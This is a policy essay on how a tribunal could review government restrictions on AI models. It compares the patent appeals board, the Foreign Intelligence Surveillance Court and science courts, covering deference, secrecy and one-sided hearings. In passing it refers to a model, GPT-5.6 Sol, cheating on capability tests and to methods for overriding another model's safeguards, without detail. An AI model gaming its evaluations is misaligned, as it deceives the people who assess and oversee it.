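A district judge's findings get slightly less protection than those of a jury or the board, because a judge can be clearly wrong without being unreasonable. Juries also explain little of their reasoning, which leaves an appeals court less to criticize. *A Functional Approach to Judicial Review of PTAB Rulings* (Eisenberg, 2019) traces the board's protection to the *Zurko* ruling. That ruling covered only findings of fact, so the Federal Circuit kept deciding legal questions for itself, which explains why the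 board's advantage was clearest on facts. Sipe reads the results as a sign that the court trusts the board's scientific expertise. That may also be true, but the court's trust doesn't prove that the board was right.

Deference on appeal can protect a poor finding. IPWatchdog's *Assessing PTAB Bias Via Analysis of ‘Dueling Expert’ IPRs* (2023) points out that the parties file expert opinions on nearly every disputed fact, so there is almost always some evidence for whatever the panel decides. The experts normally submit written reports instead of testifying live, so courts have less reason to defer to the panel than to a judge who heard the witnesses.

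Suppose an appeals court overturns 30% of a tribunal's wrong findings and 10% of its right ones. The court will affirm 88% of findings from a tribunal that is right nine times in ten, and 82% from one that is right only six times in ten. That six-point gap is too small to detect if the tribunal hears five cases a year.

The choice of which cases to appeal also distorts the affirmance rate. An owner whose patent the board has cancelled may appeal even with a weak argument, since the patent is otherwise worthless. A challenger who loses can sometimes settle or redesign the product instead. Weak appeals from owners would help explain why Sipe found that the court affirmed the board's decisions to cancel claims more often than its decisions to uphold them.

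The affirmance rate also moves for reasons unrelated to the judges' skill. The Federal Circuit affirmed the board on every issue in about 74% of appeals through 2023 and in 84% in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Trending at the PTAB*. The board's judges probably did not improve that much in a year. In *PTAB At 5 Part 3*, the law firm Sterne Kessler reported that the rate fell in the board's early years, when the court began sending back decisions that the board had not explained well enough.

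Researchers could instead compare rulings by the board and a court on the same patent. But the two apply different standards of proof, so a court can uphold a patent that the board cancels without either making a mistake. Capability findings may be easier to check. Evaluators can retest a model months later with better methods, and people often discover what it can do once it is in public use. Congress could require an AI tribunal to publish how well its findings held up.

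### Why the judges needed a boss

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, the government's principal officers. Congress may let department heads appoint "inferior" officers, whose work a confirmed official supervises. The Secretary of Commerce had appointed the board's judges, so their appointments were valid only if they were inferior officers.

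Arthrex, a medical device company, lost a patent dispute at the board and argued that the board's judges had too much power for inferior officers. The director could choose who sat on a panel and issue general instructions. But only the board could rehear a panel's decision, and appeals then went to the Federal Circuit, which is outside the executive branch.

In *United States v. Arthrex, Inc* (2021), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, that only a principal officer may make a final decision for the executive branch that no superior can review. The purpose of the Appointments Clause is "to preserve political accountability", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Rules PTAB Decisions Subject to Discretionary Review by PTO Director* (2021). Voters can blame a president for the patent office director's decisions more easily than for a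 ruling that nobody the president chose could change. The dissenters thought the director already supervised the judges closely enough.

Seven justices then agreed on a remedy, which SCOTUSblog's *Justices Craft Their Own Remedy for Violation of Constitution’s Appointments Clause* (2021) describes as the Court's own invention. They left the board in place and let the director review its final decisions. A panel's ruling can stand even if the director never reads it, as long as the director has the power to overrule it.

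Congress could avoid such review by having the president nominate a tribunal's members and the Senate confirm them, as it does for the National Labor Relations Board, but the members would then be political appointees. Either way, a political appointee must have final authority inside the agency. The Court applied this principle to a panel of medical experts in *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025).

### Enlarged panels

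Patent officials found ways to control the judges long before *Arthrex*. In the early 1990s, a panel of the board's predecessor ruled for Kuriappan Alappat, who had invented a way to improve oscilloscope displays. The head of the patent office ordered a rehearing and added five members to the panel, including senior officials. The new members outvoted the original three. In 1994 the Federal Circuit held that the head of the office had the power to do this, but it rejected the enlarged panel's conclusion.

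The newer board also added judges to a panel in the dispute that reached the Federal Circuit as *Nidec v. Zhongshan Broad Ocean* (2017). Two of the three original judges had refused to hear a challenge because it was filed too late. The board added two judges for the rehearing, and both sided with the dissenter. In a separate opinion, Judge Timothy Dyk questioned whether adding judges was a proper way to make the board's rulings consistent.

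The government told the justices in *Arthrex* that the director could influence outcomes indirectly. Chief Justice Roberts thought this made the problem worse, because it left the parties with "neither an impartial decision by a panel of experts nor a transparent decision" for which an official takes responsibility. After the ruling, a director who disagreed with a panel could say so openly.

### Refusing to hear the case

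Directors can exert far more influence by deciding which challenges to admit. The 2011 act bars them from admitting a weak challenge but does not require them to admit a strong one, and it makes the decision "final and nonappealable". In 2020 the patent office adopted *Apple v. Fintiv* as a precedent, which let panels refuse a challenge if a court was likely to decide the same dispute first. Lawyers use the term "discretionary denial" for a refusal made for reasons unrelated to the strength of the challenge.

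Such denials multiplied after March 2025, when Acting Director Coke Morgan Stewart took over from the panels the decision whether to refuse petitions on discretionary grounds. WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Memorandum Regarding Director Institution of AIA Proceedings* (2025) explains that panels then considered only the petitions she had not already refused. Her office also began protecting patents in force for more than six years, reasoning that their owners had "settled expectations".

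That October her successor, John Squires, took over the rest of the admission decision. IPWatchdog's *Squires Takes Over All IPR Institution Decisions in Memo to PTAB Judges* (2025) reports that he wanted to address a perception that the board had an incentive to admit cases because more cases meant more work for its judges. The Federal Circuit had rejected a constitutional claim based on this kind of incentive in *Mobility Workx v. Unified Patents* (2021). Squires consulted at least three of the board's judges on each petition, but their advice was not public. According to MBHB's *The Fall Brings Significant Changes to PTAB Practice* (2025), he refused 13 petitions in his first notice, on October 31, which was a single page and gave no reasons.

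| Fiscal year (October to September) | Who decided admission | Petitions admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Panels of three judges | 68% |
| 2025 | Panels alone until March, then the director followed by panels | 50% |
| 2026 | The director, from late October | 41% |

These rates come from Legal 500's *IPR By The Numbers* (2026). The drop in the middle was sharper than the annual figures show. *The Thaw Begins* (Crouch, 2026) put the six-week average at around 15% in August and September 2025.

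In fiscal 2026 the patent office refused 438 petitions on discretionary grounds and 114 on the merits or for other reasons. It admitted 379, or 77% of those that got past the discretionary stage, which is a higher rate than in 2024. The surviving petitions may have been stronger than average, but the main obstacle was the director's policy, not the quality of the technical arguments.

Companies responded by filing fewer petitions for this and a similar procedure. The total fell from 1,433 in fiscal 2025 to 500 a year later, which left the board's technically trained judges with far fewer disputes to decide. Many challengers turned to reexamination, in which a patent examiner reconsiders the patent and the challenger usually takes little further part. National Law Review's *PTAB Panels Regain Merits-Based Institution as Reexamination Filings Rise* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026,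 reexamination requests outnumbered inter partes petitions for the first time since the 2011 act.

There are reasonable arguments for a strict filter. C4IP cites a patent office study in which 54% of petitions were among several against the same patent, and a small company can run out of money defending the same invention repeatedly. Squires has also argued that Congress meant these reviews to replace litigation, not duplicate it. But the filter later took in wider economic policy. In March 2026 he added factors such as whether the products in dispute were made in the United States, as Steptoe's *Director Squires Issues Memorandum on Additional Factors to Consider* (2026) explains, although where a product is made has no bearing on whether the patent is valid.

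Courts have mostly declined to interfere with the director's discretion, which the Federal Circuit's decision in *In re Motorola Solutions* left largely beyond judicial review. On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear Google's challenge to the "settled expectations" policy, according to CNA's *Supreme Court rejects Google challenge to US patent agency review policy* (2026). Intel and Google had also asked the Court to review the *Fintiv* precedent. Law360's *Intel, Google Fight Wide Berth Given To Patent Office Director* quotes their complaint that the Federal Circuit had given the director "free rein". The government urged the justices to reject that petition too.

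In *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, Squires and Duffy (2026) told the judges that from November 16 panels would again decide whether a challenge was strong enough, while Squires would keep the discretionary stage. They wrote that the perception of self-interest, one of the reasons for taking that power from the panels, had "no basis in fact or reality". By their count, discretionary denials fell from about 60% of petitions in June 2025 to 15% in September 2026. They attribute the drop to challengers adapting to the new criteria, but it may have happened because the challengers with the weakest prospects stopped filing.

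The panels must follow the director's instructions. The statute allows them to admit a petition with a promising challenge to just one claim, but according to Mayer Brown's *USPTO Returns Merits-Based Institution Decisions To The PTAB* (2026), panels must now refuse a petition unless it makes a good case against a "substantial majority" of the claims it challenges. If the evidence on a claim is evenly balanced, the patent owner prevails. A different panel will conduct the trial, which should make it easier for judges to reach a different view of a case that their colleagues admitted.

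Patent lawyers told Kass (2026, *Squires' PTAB Handover May Have Limited Effect On Filings*) they welcomed the modest gain in transparency but doubted that the number of cases would change much. A proposed rule would go further by barring challenges if another forum had already upheld the claims or would probably rule first. The White House budget office has been reviewing it since July, and the patent office had not issued a final version by mid-November.

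### An AI board in the Commerce Department

Suppose Congress amended section 8 of the FRONTIER Act so that three judges trained in law and machine learning heard the developer's objections, instead of the Secretary's hearing officer. They could follow the dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating without having the technical background explained to them. The patent board's record also gives some reason to expect that they would disagree with their own agency. The board reviews patents that the agency's examiners have already approved. By Sipe's account, nearly 70% of its final decisions in inter partes reviews cancelled the patent in full, and a further 16% cancelled some claims.

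An examiner, however, ranks well below the board's judges and has no say over their jobs. An AI board would review an order from the Secretary, who would also have appointed its members if it followed the patent board's model. *Arthrex* would then require that a Senate-confirmed official be able to overrule them, and the obvious candidate is the same Secretary. The bill's new Under Secretary for AI Security, who reports to the Secretary, would not be much more independent. Congress could put the board in a different department, but both departments would still answer to the president.

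Discretion over which appeals to hear would do more damage in AI cases than it has in patent cases. A company that cannot get its challenge before the patent board can still argue in court that the patent is invalid, with a full trial and its own witnesses. A developer under section 8 gets only a deferential review of the department's record. If the Secretary could turn away appeals as freely as Squires has turned away petitions, the developer might never put its evidence to a technically trained judge. The patent office adopted its criteria for discretionary denial largely through memos and individual rulings, so a Commerce Department with the same freedom could favor developers that build data centers in the United States or accept the military's contract terms. Congress would need to give developers a right to be heard, as the July bill does.

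Assigning judges to cases would need rules too. A Secretary who did not want to overrule a board publicly could instead assign the case to sympathetic members, who would be easy to identify on a board of six or seven. Drawing panels by lot and forbidding anyone to enlarge them after a ruling would make that much harder. Neither rule would conflict with *Arthrex* as long as the Secretary could still reverse the result.

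The patent board's timetable is too slow for AI cases. If a case took 18 months, a 90-day emergency order would expire before the ruling unless the Secretary renewed it about five times. An AI board would have to keep section 8's 30-day limit and do without most of the patent board's trial procedure. It also could not take over every dispute. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the government seeks civil penalties, and the bill's daily fines would probably raise the same issue.

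An expert board could weaken a developer's position in court. Judges might defer more readily to a ruling signed by three specialists than to a finding by the Secretary alone, even if the Secretary had picked the specialists and set their instructions. That version of the proposal is the least attractive because it would give a political decision the credibility of a scientific one.

A board that disagreed with the Secretary could be very useful to the judges who later review the Secretary's decision. In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), the Supreme Court held that when an agency overrules its own hearing examiner, a court must weigh the examiner's findings as part of the record. Suppose the board found that the department had changed its scoring rule after seeing GPT-5.6 Sol's results, and the Secretary restricted the model anyway. The generalist judge would have a technical critique from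 inside the government to weigh against the Secretary's reasons. This would require a statute that makes the board publish its findings before the Secretary acts on them, and makes the Secretary answer them in writing.

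## What has the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shown about a court that works in secret?

A board that has to publish its findings needs evidence it can publish, but in an AI case some of the evidence might be classified and some might show readers how to misuse the model. The government could therefore argue that the dispute belongs in a closed court. The United States has had one since 1978, when Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court after a Senate investigation found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans, including Martin Luther King Jr., without warrants.

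### Who sits on the court and whom they hear

The court's members are federal district judges who keep their ordinary cases at home and take turns in Washington, usually for a week at a time. The U.S. Code now provides for 11 judges from at least seven judicial circuits, and none may serve more than seven years. The court originally had seven judges, the number still listed in the U.S. Code's *Designation of judges* (1994), and Congress added four in October 2001. The Chief Justice alone chooses the judges, which some critics see as a capture risk. Several bills discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)* (2014) would have divided this power or given it to others.

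A typical case begins when the FBI wants to monitor someone it suspects of working for a foreign power. An agent swears to the facts, the Attorney General approves the application, and the government sends the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's staff lawyers read the draft and raise problems. The judge then decides whether the facts give probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone or account in question. The U.S. Code's term for the result is an "ex parte order", meaning that the judge hears only the government's side. The target isn't told and usually never finds out.

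If the judge refuses, the government cannot take the same application to another judge, but it can appeal to a separate review court of three judges and from there to the Supreme Court. If the judge approves, nobody who might object knows enough to appeal, so the review court had no cases until 2002.

The court's judges have no special training in surveillance technology, and they serve part-time for at most seven years, which gives them little time to acquire it. The court's record is therefore little evidence of whether expert judges would do better on AI. It is much better evidence of what happens when a court hears only one side and outsiders can't read its rulings.

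### Why the approval rate misleads

From 1979 through 2012 the court approved more than 33,900 applications and refused 11, and critics often cite those figures to call it a rubber stamp. The figures don't show judges' objections to drafts, because the government usually changes or withdraws an application when it learns that the judge will not sign it. Two official counts for 2025 differ in how they treat such drafts. The Justice Department (2026) counts only final applications, while the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also counts drafts that the government dropped after hearing that the judge would refuse them.

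| What the count covers | Decided | Approved as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final applications for electronic surveillance, 2025 (Justice Department) | 250 | 242 | 8 | not given | 0 |
| Surveillance and search applications, including dropped drafts, 2025 (Administrative Office) | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 |
| The same count for 2024 (Administrative Office) | 307 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 |

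By the wider count, judges changed or refused 39% of applications in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier. The increase could mean stricter judges or weaker applications. The count excludes cases in which the government answered a judge's doubts by adding facts to the application, but it includes changes as small as a new reporting requirement or a shorter time limit.

The judges sometimes refuse important requests. In January 2025, the court rejected a surveillance technique because its proposed use did not meet the statute's requirements, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025).

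The government's win rate before an AI tribunal could be misleading in the same way. The Commerce Department could drop a weak order before the tribunal ruled, as it lifted the controls on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days. The published record would then consist mostly of cases the department expected to win. A statute could require the tribunal to report withdrawn orders too.

### The telephone records

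In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists an order from the court telling a Verizon company to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Judges had approved such orders since 2006 under a part of the Patriot Act that let the FBI demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts needed all of it to find the few calls that mattered.

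By the summer of 2013, 14 judges had signed 34 of these orders. None wrote an opinion explaining why the statute allowed the program until August of that year, after the leak. In May 2015, a federal appeals court in New York ruled unanimously, in a challenge by the American Civil Liberties Union, that the statute did not allow it. The lack of an opposing side probably doesn't fully explain the earlier approvals, since a trial judge in New York also upheld the program after hearing both sides. But approvals from 14 judges who each read their predecessors' orders and no opposing brief are much weaker evidence that the program was lawful than 14 independent opinions would be.

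The court also struggled to find out whether the NSA was following its orders. It had allowed analysts to search the records only with phone numbers that they had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. In early 2009 the government admitted that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on an automatic alert list had met that standard. The NSA said that nobody at the agency had a complete technical understanding of the system. Judge Reggie Walton restricted the program for months. In 2013 he told the Washington Post that the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government told it and had no capacity to investigate violations.

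This was partly a technical failure, and a judge with an engineering degree might have asked better questions about the alert list. But only the government would have been there to answer them. A judge asking how the Commerce Department had tested a model would have the same problem if the developer were absent.

### What the inspector general found in the files

In October 2016 the FBI obtained permission to monitor Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign on foreign policy. A different judge approved the original application and each of its three renewals. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications.

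The FBI presented Page's contacts with Russian intelligence officers as suspicious, but did not tell the court that he had been an approved CIA contact for several years and had given the agency information about some of those contacts. When an FBI agent asked about this in 2017, an FBI lawyer altered an email so that it said Page had not been a source. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he also did not accept its explanations for the errors. The Justice Department conceded that the last two orders had lacked enough evidence.

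Horowitz then checked whether the Page case was unusual. In March 2020 he reported on a sample of 29 other applications. For each one, agents should have kept a file with a document supporting every factual claim. The FBI could not find four of the files, and his staff found apparent errors or unsupported claims in all of the other 25 applications, averaging about 20 each. After a further review, the department counted 209 errors in the sample and considered only four material. The typical application was therefore much less misleading than the ones on Page, although the department was judging its own mistakes.

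The judges had approved all of these applications. They saw only what the FBI chose to include, so it took an investigator with access to the FBI's files to find the problems. A developer would be in a much better position than Page was. If the department told a judge that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 71-hour time horizon and left out the 11.3-hour figure, OpenAI would point out the omission the same day.

That protection is missing when the agency finds that a model falls below the capability threshold, because the developer then has no reason to point out weaknesses in the test. Unless the law lets somebody else object, a closed review of that finding would be as one-sided as the hearings on Page.

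### Outside advocates

Congress responded to the Snowden disclosures with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which ended the bulk collection of phone records and required the government to consider publishing the court's significant opinions. The act also required the court to keep a list of at least five outsiders who could argue before it. The court must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. The first appointee was Preston Burton, a criminal defense lawyer known for representing accused spies, according to The Intercept (2015).

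These appointments remain rare. The Administrative Office reported seven in 2024, shared among five people, in a year with 352 applications. The government is therefore alone with the judge in nearly all cases. This doesn't prove that judges are avoiding advocates, because few applications raise a new legal question. An advocate also has less power than a defense lawyer. She may address only the issues the court identifies, sees only the material the court considers relevant, and has no client to tell her when the government has its facts wrong. Neither the Page errors nor most of the mistakes in Horowitz's sample were questions of law, so the court would often not have appointed an advocate in those cases under the 2015 rule.

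A 2024 law, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, tried to fix some of this. The court must now assign lawyers to review each application to monitor an American inside the country and write the judge an analysis of its evidence and weaknesses. Applicants must certify that their applications are accurate and complete, and must include any information they know of that might favor the target. Congress also required the court to appoint an advocate for its annual review of Section 702, a program under which agencies collect foreigners' communications without an individual order for each target. The court can skip the appointment if it would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay.

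The advocates have made some difference. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that they now comment on every annual review, and that their participation led to tighter limits on disclosing information about Americans when officials use the program to vet travelers. Goitein (2026), a longtime critic of the program at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress in January that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases. She also objected that the 2024 law narrowed the issues advocates may address and favored former government staff for the role.

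The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people, four of whom hold technical posts, including the chief technology officers of two security companies. None of those four was among the five people the court appointed in 2024. Still, a generalist court can evidently keep cleared engineers available, and an ordinary court hearing AI cases could do the same without becoming a specialized one.

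### The ruling that missed its deadline

The 2024 law also gave the government 180 days to finish reviewing a significant opinion for publication. In 2025, ODNI released the January opinion on the surveillance technique after 164 days, and released a March 18 opinion on September 12, after 178 days (ODNI, 2026). If an AI ruling took that long to publish, developers might already have stopped building the kind of model it described.

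The court ruled on Section 702 on March 17, 2026, but the government still had not released the opinion on October 27, 44 days after the deadline, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The article cites reports by Wired and the New York Times that the judge objected to filters that let analysts find an American's messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The court still authorized the program for another year. Eight days after the ruling, a government fact sheet reported 98.9% FBI compliance on searches for Americans.

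*Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that the compliance rate left out the filtered searches because they never entered the records that auditors check. If so, the rate would be seriously flawed, but outsiders cannot check how many such searches there were without the opinion.

Congress needed the opinion because Section 702 was up for renewal. The section expired on June 12 with the rest of Title VII of the surveillance act, though collection can continue until March 2027 under the court's existing order. The court still oversees that collection and hears applications to monitor individual targets, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that senators were still debating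 in late November whether to attach a renewal to a larger bill.

The government also keeps minor facts secret. When the Administrative Office first published its report for 2024, it blacked out the number of Section 702 certifications the government had submitted, because the Justice Department said the number was classified. The office restored the number in June 2025, after the executive branch declassified it, according to the office's page *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. If officials classify a count of annual filings, they will probably classify AI test scores too.

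### What an AI case would need to hide

Secrecy in an AI appeal would have several sources, and they call for different precautions.

| Sensitive material | Who must not see it | What the developer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and attack methods that could help somebody misuse a model | The public | Usually all of it, though some material would require cleared staff |
| The developer's own trade secrets, such as training methods | Rivals and the public | All of it |
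| Results from a rival's model that the agency used for comparison | Rivals, including this developer | Its outside lawyers and experts could see it under a court order |
| Intelligence sources, such as an informant in a foreign hacking group | Anyone without clearance | Possibly only a summary, unless its lawyers have clearance |

Publishing tests can be dangerous. A list of prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious would help people who want to cause harm, and so would a working method for overriding Claude Fable 5's safeguards. This is a reason to keep the material from the public, but not necessarily from the developer, which often needs the details to fix the problem and may well have seen them before the judge does.

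A surveillance target cannot take part in the court's hearings because a spy who learns of the wiretap will stop using the phone. A developer, by contrast, has to know about a restriction to obey it. It also knows its own model, often better than the agency does, and can rerun the disputed test. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that asks for a hearing gets access to all the information the Secretary relied on. Congress therefore has no reason to copy the surveillance court's one-sided hearings for most AI disputes.

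The closest precedent for an AI developer is Yahoo, which refused in 2007 to obey directives issued under a forerunner of Section 702. It lost in the surveillance court and then, in 2008, in the review court. Its lawyers argued the case without seeing some of the procedures the government showed the judges. The review court published its opinion in early 2009 without naming Yahoo, so other companies could read the ruling but didn't learn who had brought the challenge. Marc Zwillinger, who represented Yahoo, is now one of the court's eligible advocates.

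Ordinary courts have better ways of handling secret evidence. In patent and trade secret cases, judges routinely seal documents and let only the other side's outside lawyers and experts read them. The federal district court in Washington heard hundreds of challenges from Guantánamo detainees, using classified evidence that cleared defense lawyers read in a secure building. The FRONTIER Act would send emergency orders to the same court. Some of its judges have also sat on the surveillance court, so they wouldn't need a new institution to learn how to handle secrets.

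Courts have also limited the government's use of evidence that a company hasn't seen. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. When the Supreme Court upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, it relied only on the public record, not on the classified evidence the government had filed.

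Ordinary judges can be too trusting as well. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), widows of civilians killed in an Air Force plane crash asked for the accident report, and the government said it contained military secrets. The Supreme Court accepted the claim without reading the report. The government declassified it decades later, and it described poor maintenance and contained little or nothing about secret equipment. A judge in an AI case should at least read the material privately before agreeing to withhold it.

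The case for a closed procedure is stronger when the key evidence comes from an intelligence source. Suppose the department restricts a model because an informant reported that a foreign group had used it to plan an attack on a power grid. The developer could dispute whether its model was capable of that, but not whether the informant was telling the truth. A security-cleared advocate of the kind the surveillance court uses would help, particularly if she could talk to the developer before reading the secret evidence and pass on questions about the model.

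In 1996 Congress created the Alien Terrorist Removal Court for a similar problem, deciding whether to deport suspected terrorists on classified evidence. The person facing deportation would get an unclassified summary detailed enough to prepare a defense, and cleared lawyers could challenge the secret evidence on behalf of permanent residents. That is a fairer model than the surveillance court for a party who knows about the case. But the government brought no cases there in more than 25 years, which suggests that officials avoid such a court when they have other options.

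### The White House testing framework

The government made the rules for testing AI models secret before any court had to review a result. In early August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which it describes as voluntary and says it finalized on August 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, writes that the administration has not disclosed what the framework contains, which companies take part, or its legal basis. He works for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power.

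Protect Democracy Project requested the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On September 1 it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science policy. The case, *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*, includes a supporting statement from Arthur Rothrock, whose company, Legion, had sued over the loss of Claude Fable 5. The group asked the court to order the release of the unclassified material by September 30, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*.

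The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. A spokesperson added that the government would not necessarily share even unclassified material with everyone, TechRadar reports.

The argument about classified tests is sound but limited. A published test for help with cyberattacks could guide attackers, and developers might train their models to pass it without making them safer. The spokesperson's remark is a much weaker defense, since the information act requires an agency to release a requested record unless an exemption applies. There are exemptions for classified information and for confidential business records, and the latter may cover much of what the companies supplied. Agencies must still release the parts of a document that no exemption covers, and a judge can read the rest in private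 to check the government's claims.

Protect Democracy also warns that officials could use a secret process to reward some companies and punish others. It has no proof that this has happened under the framework, and companies are supposed to be free to decline. But the concern is reasonable because Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

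METR protects its tests by withholding most of the tasks, but it publishes how it fits the curve, how it treats cheating and how wide the resulting interval is. The government could do the same by publishing its capability thresholds, scoring rules and grounds for a finding while withholding the questions. If it also kept the scoring rules secret, outsiders could not tell whether it had changed them after seeing a model's results.

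## Can a panel of scientists give an answer that binds?

If the government published its scoring rules in advance, it could send the remaining technical questions to scientists instead of judges, and a statute could make the scientists' answer final. Officials often ask scientists for advice but rarely promise to follow it.

### Advice, replies and final answers

In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hired a federation of scientific societies to study sulfites, which keep food from discoloring but had caused severe allergic reactions, some of them fatal. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) recounts that the federation's panel first suggested warning labels. After a public meeting, it instead recommended banning sulfites from some foods, including fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA followed this advice but was not required to.

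Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must explain itself if it proposes an air quality standard that differs in an important way from the recommendation of its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. In 2006 the committee wanted an annual limit on fine soot of 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic meter, and the EPA kept the limit at 15. The D.C. Circuit sent that limit back in 2009 because the agency had not adequately explained how it protected public health, and the EPA lowered it to 12 in 2012. The committee's advice did not bind the EPA, but it gave the judges something to compare the agency's reasons with.

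A few panels can bind others. The US Preventive Services Task Force, a group of volunteer medical experts, grades screening tests and preventive drugs. Under the Affordable Care Act, most private health insurers must cover any service the panel grades A or B at no cost to the patient.

### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, distrusted advisory committees because their members often arrived with fixed opinions and lacked public accountability. In 1967 he proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" for disputes that mix science with morals or politics. *Science Court* (Jurs 2010) reports that he wanted to deal with the scientific questions separately, keep the judges apart from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination. The judges would be scientists from a neighboring field because they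 were less likely to have already taken sides.

The "science court", as a journalist nicknamed it, would not have bound anyone. Kantrowitz expected policymakers to use its findings and make the moral and political choices themselves. In 1976 he chaired a Ford administration task force that worked out the details. The court's opinion would list the statements that both sides accepted, its findings on the disputed ones, and the points on which it had no basis for a finding. An article on the plan, *Proposed Science Court*, adds that each conclusion would stand only until new evidence arose. New evidence about an AI model might arise within a few weeks.

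About 250 people debated the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. The physicist Barry Casper objected that choosing which questions to ask already involves values. Other critics doubted that anyone could be competent to judge a technical dispute without already having a view on it. Some feared that the public would treat the findings as official truth and forget the qualifications. Supporters still planned a trial, and 28 scientific organizations had endorsed one by January 1977. Then Jimmy Carter took office, and his White House had other priorities. Minnesota's governor suggested using the procedure for a fight over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed to take part. Jurs would go further than Kantrowitz and have Congress create a federal court that decides complex scientific cases instead of advising on them.

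*The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) describes the smaller experiments that Mazur and Kantrowitz ran at universities. Mazur, a member of the task force, refereed one in Syracuse on the possible hazards of power lines. He asked two scientists who believed the lines were harmful to list their factual claims, sent the list to their opponents for criticism, and returned it to the two scientists to revise. The two sides had appeared at the same hearings but had never talked directly, and they turned out to disagree about less than they had thought.

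Mazur also found that the claims still in dispute at the end were always ones nobody could settle with the existing data. He concluded that the judges were unnecessary, because they would usually have to rule that neither side was clearly right. A referee who listed the agreed facts and the open questions would do as well. Those lists would help a judge reviewing an AI restriction, but the judge would still have to decide whether the restriction stands.

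His other lesson is that in every experiment, the side losing the political fight wanted to take part and the side winning had to be pushed. A developer whose model the Commerce Department had restricted would probably welcome a panel of scientists, while the department would see only a risk of losing. If the department had cleared the model, its critics would want the panel and the developer would not. A voluntary panel would therefore hear few cases, so Congress would have to make participation compulsory.

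### The aspartame board

The closest thing to a full science court was an FDA board on aspartame, an artificial sweetener made by G.D. Searle. The agency approved aspartame in July 1974, over the objections of no one at first, but John Olney, a psychiatry professor who had studied how some amino acids damage animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, then objected. FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) records that they gave up their right to a formal hearing in exchange for a board of three scientists from outside the agency. The FDA had never used this procedure. The agency first spent years checking Searle's studies, so the board did not hold its hearing until January 1980.

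Olney, Searle and the FDA's food bureau nominated candidates, and the acting commissioner chose two professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one from the University of California, San Diego. The agency asked them whether aspartame could damage the brain or cause brain tumors. It also asked whether to allow aspartame in food, a question that Kantrowitz would have kept from the scientists.

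In October 1980 the board found no increased risk of brain damage from aspartame, but it thought the rat studies did not rule out tumors, and it withdrew the approval pending more animal tests. Under the FDA's rules this was only an initial decision, which the commissioner could affirm or reverse. In July 1981 the new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, accepted the finding on brain damage, reversed the one on tumors, and approved aspartame.

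Much of the disagreement concerned rats that had eaten no aspartame. In Searle's studies, 7 of 356 untreated rats had brain tumors. The board gave considerable weight to published research that put the natural rate below 1%. At a rate of 0.7%, Searle should have found two or three tumors, so the board doubted that the main studies could show whether aspartame was safe. Hayes gave more weight to other data, including a National Cancer Institute count of 8 tumors in 368 rats of the same strain, close to Searle's rate. He reasoned that researchers are more likely to overlook a tumor than to record one by mistake. He also cited a new Japanese study that the board had not seen.

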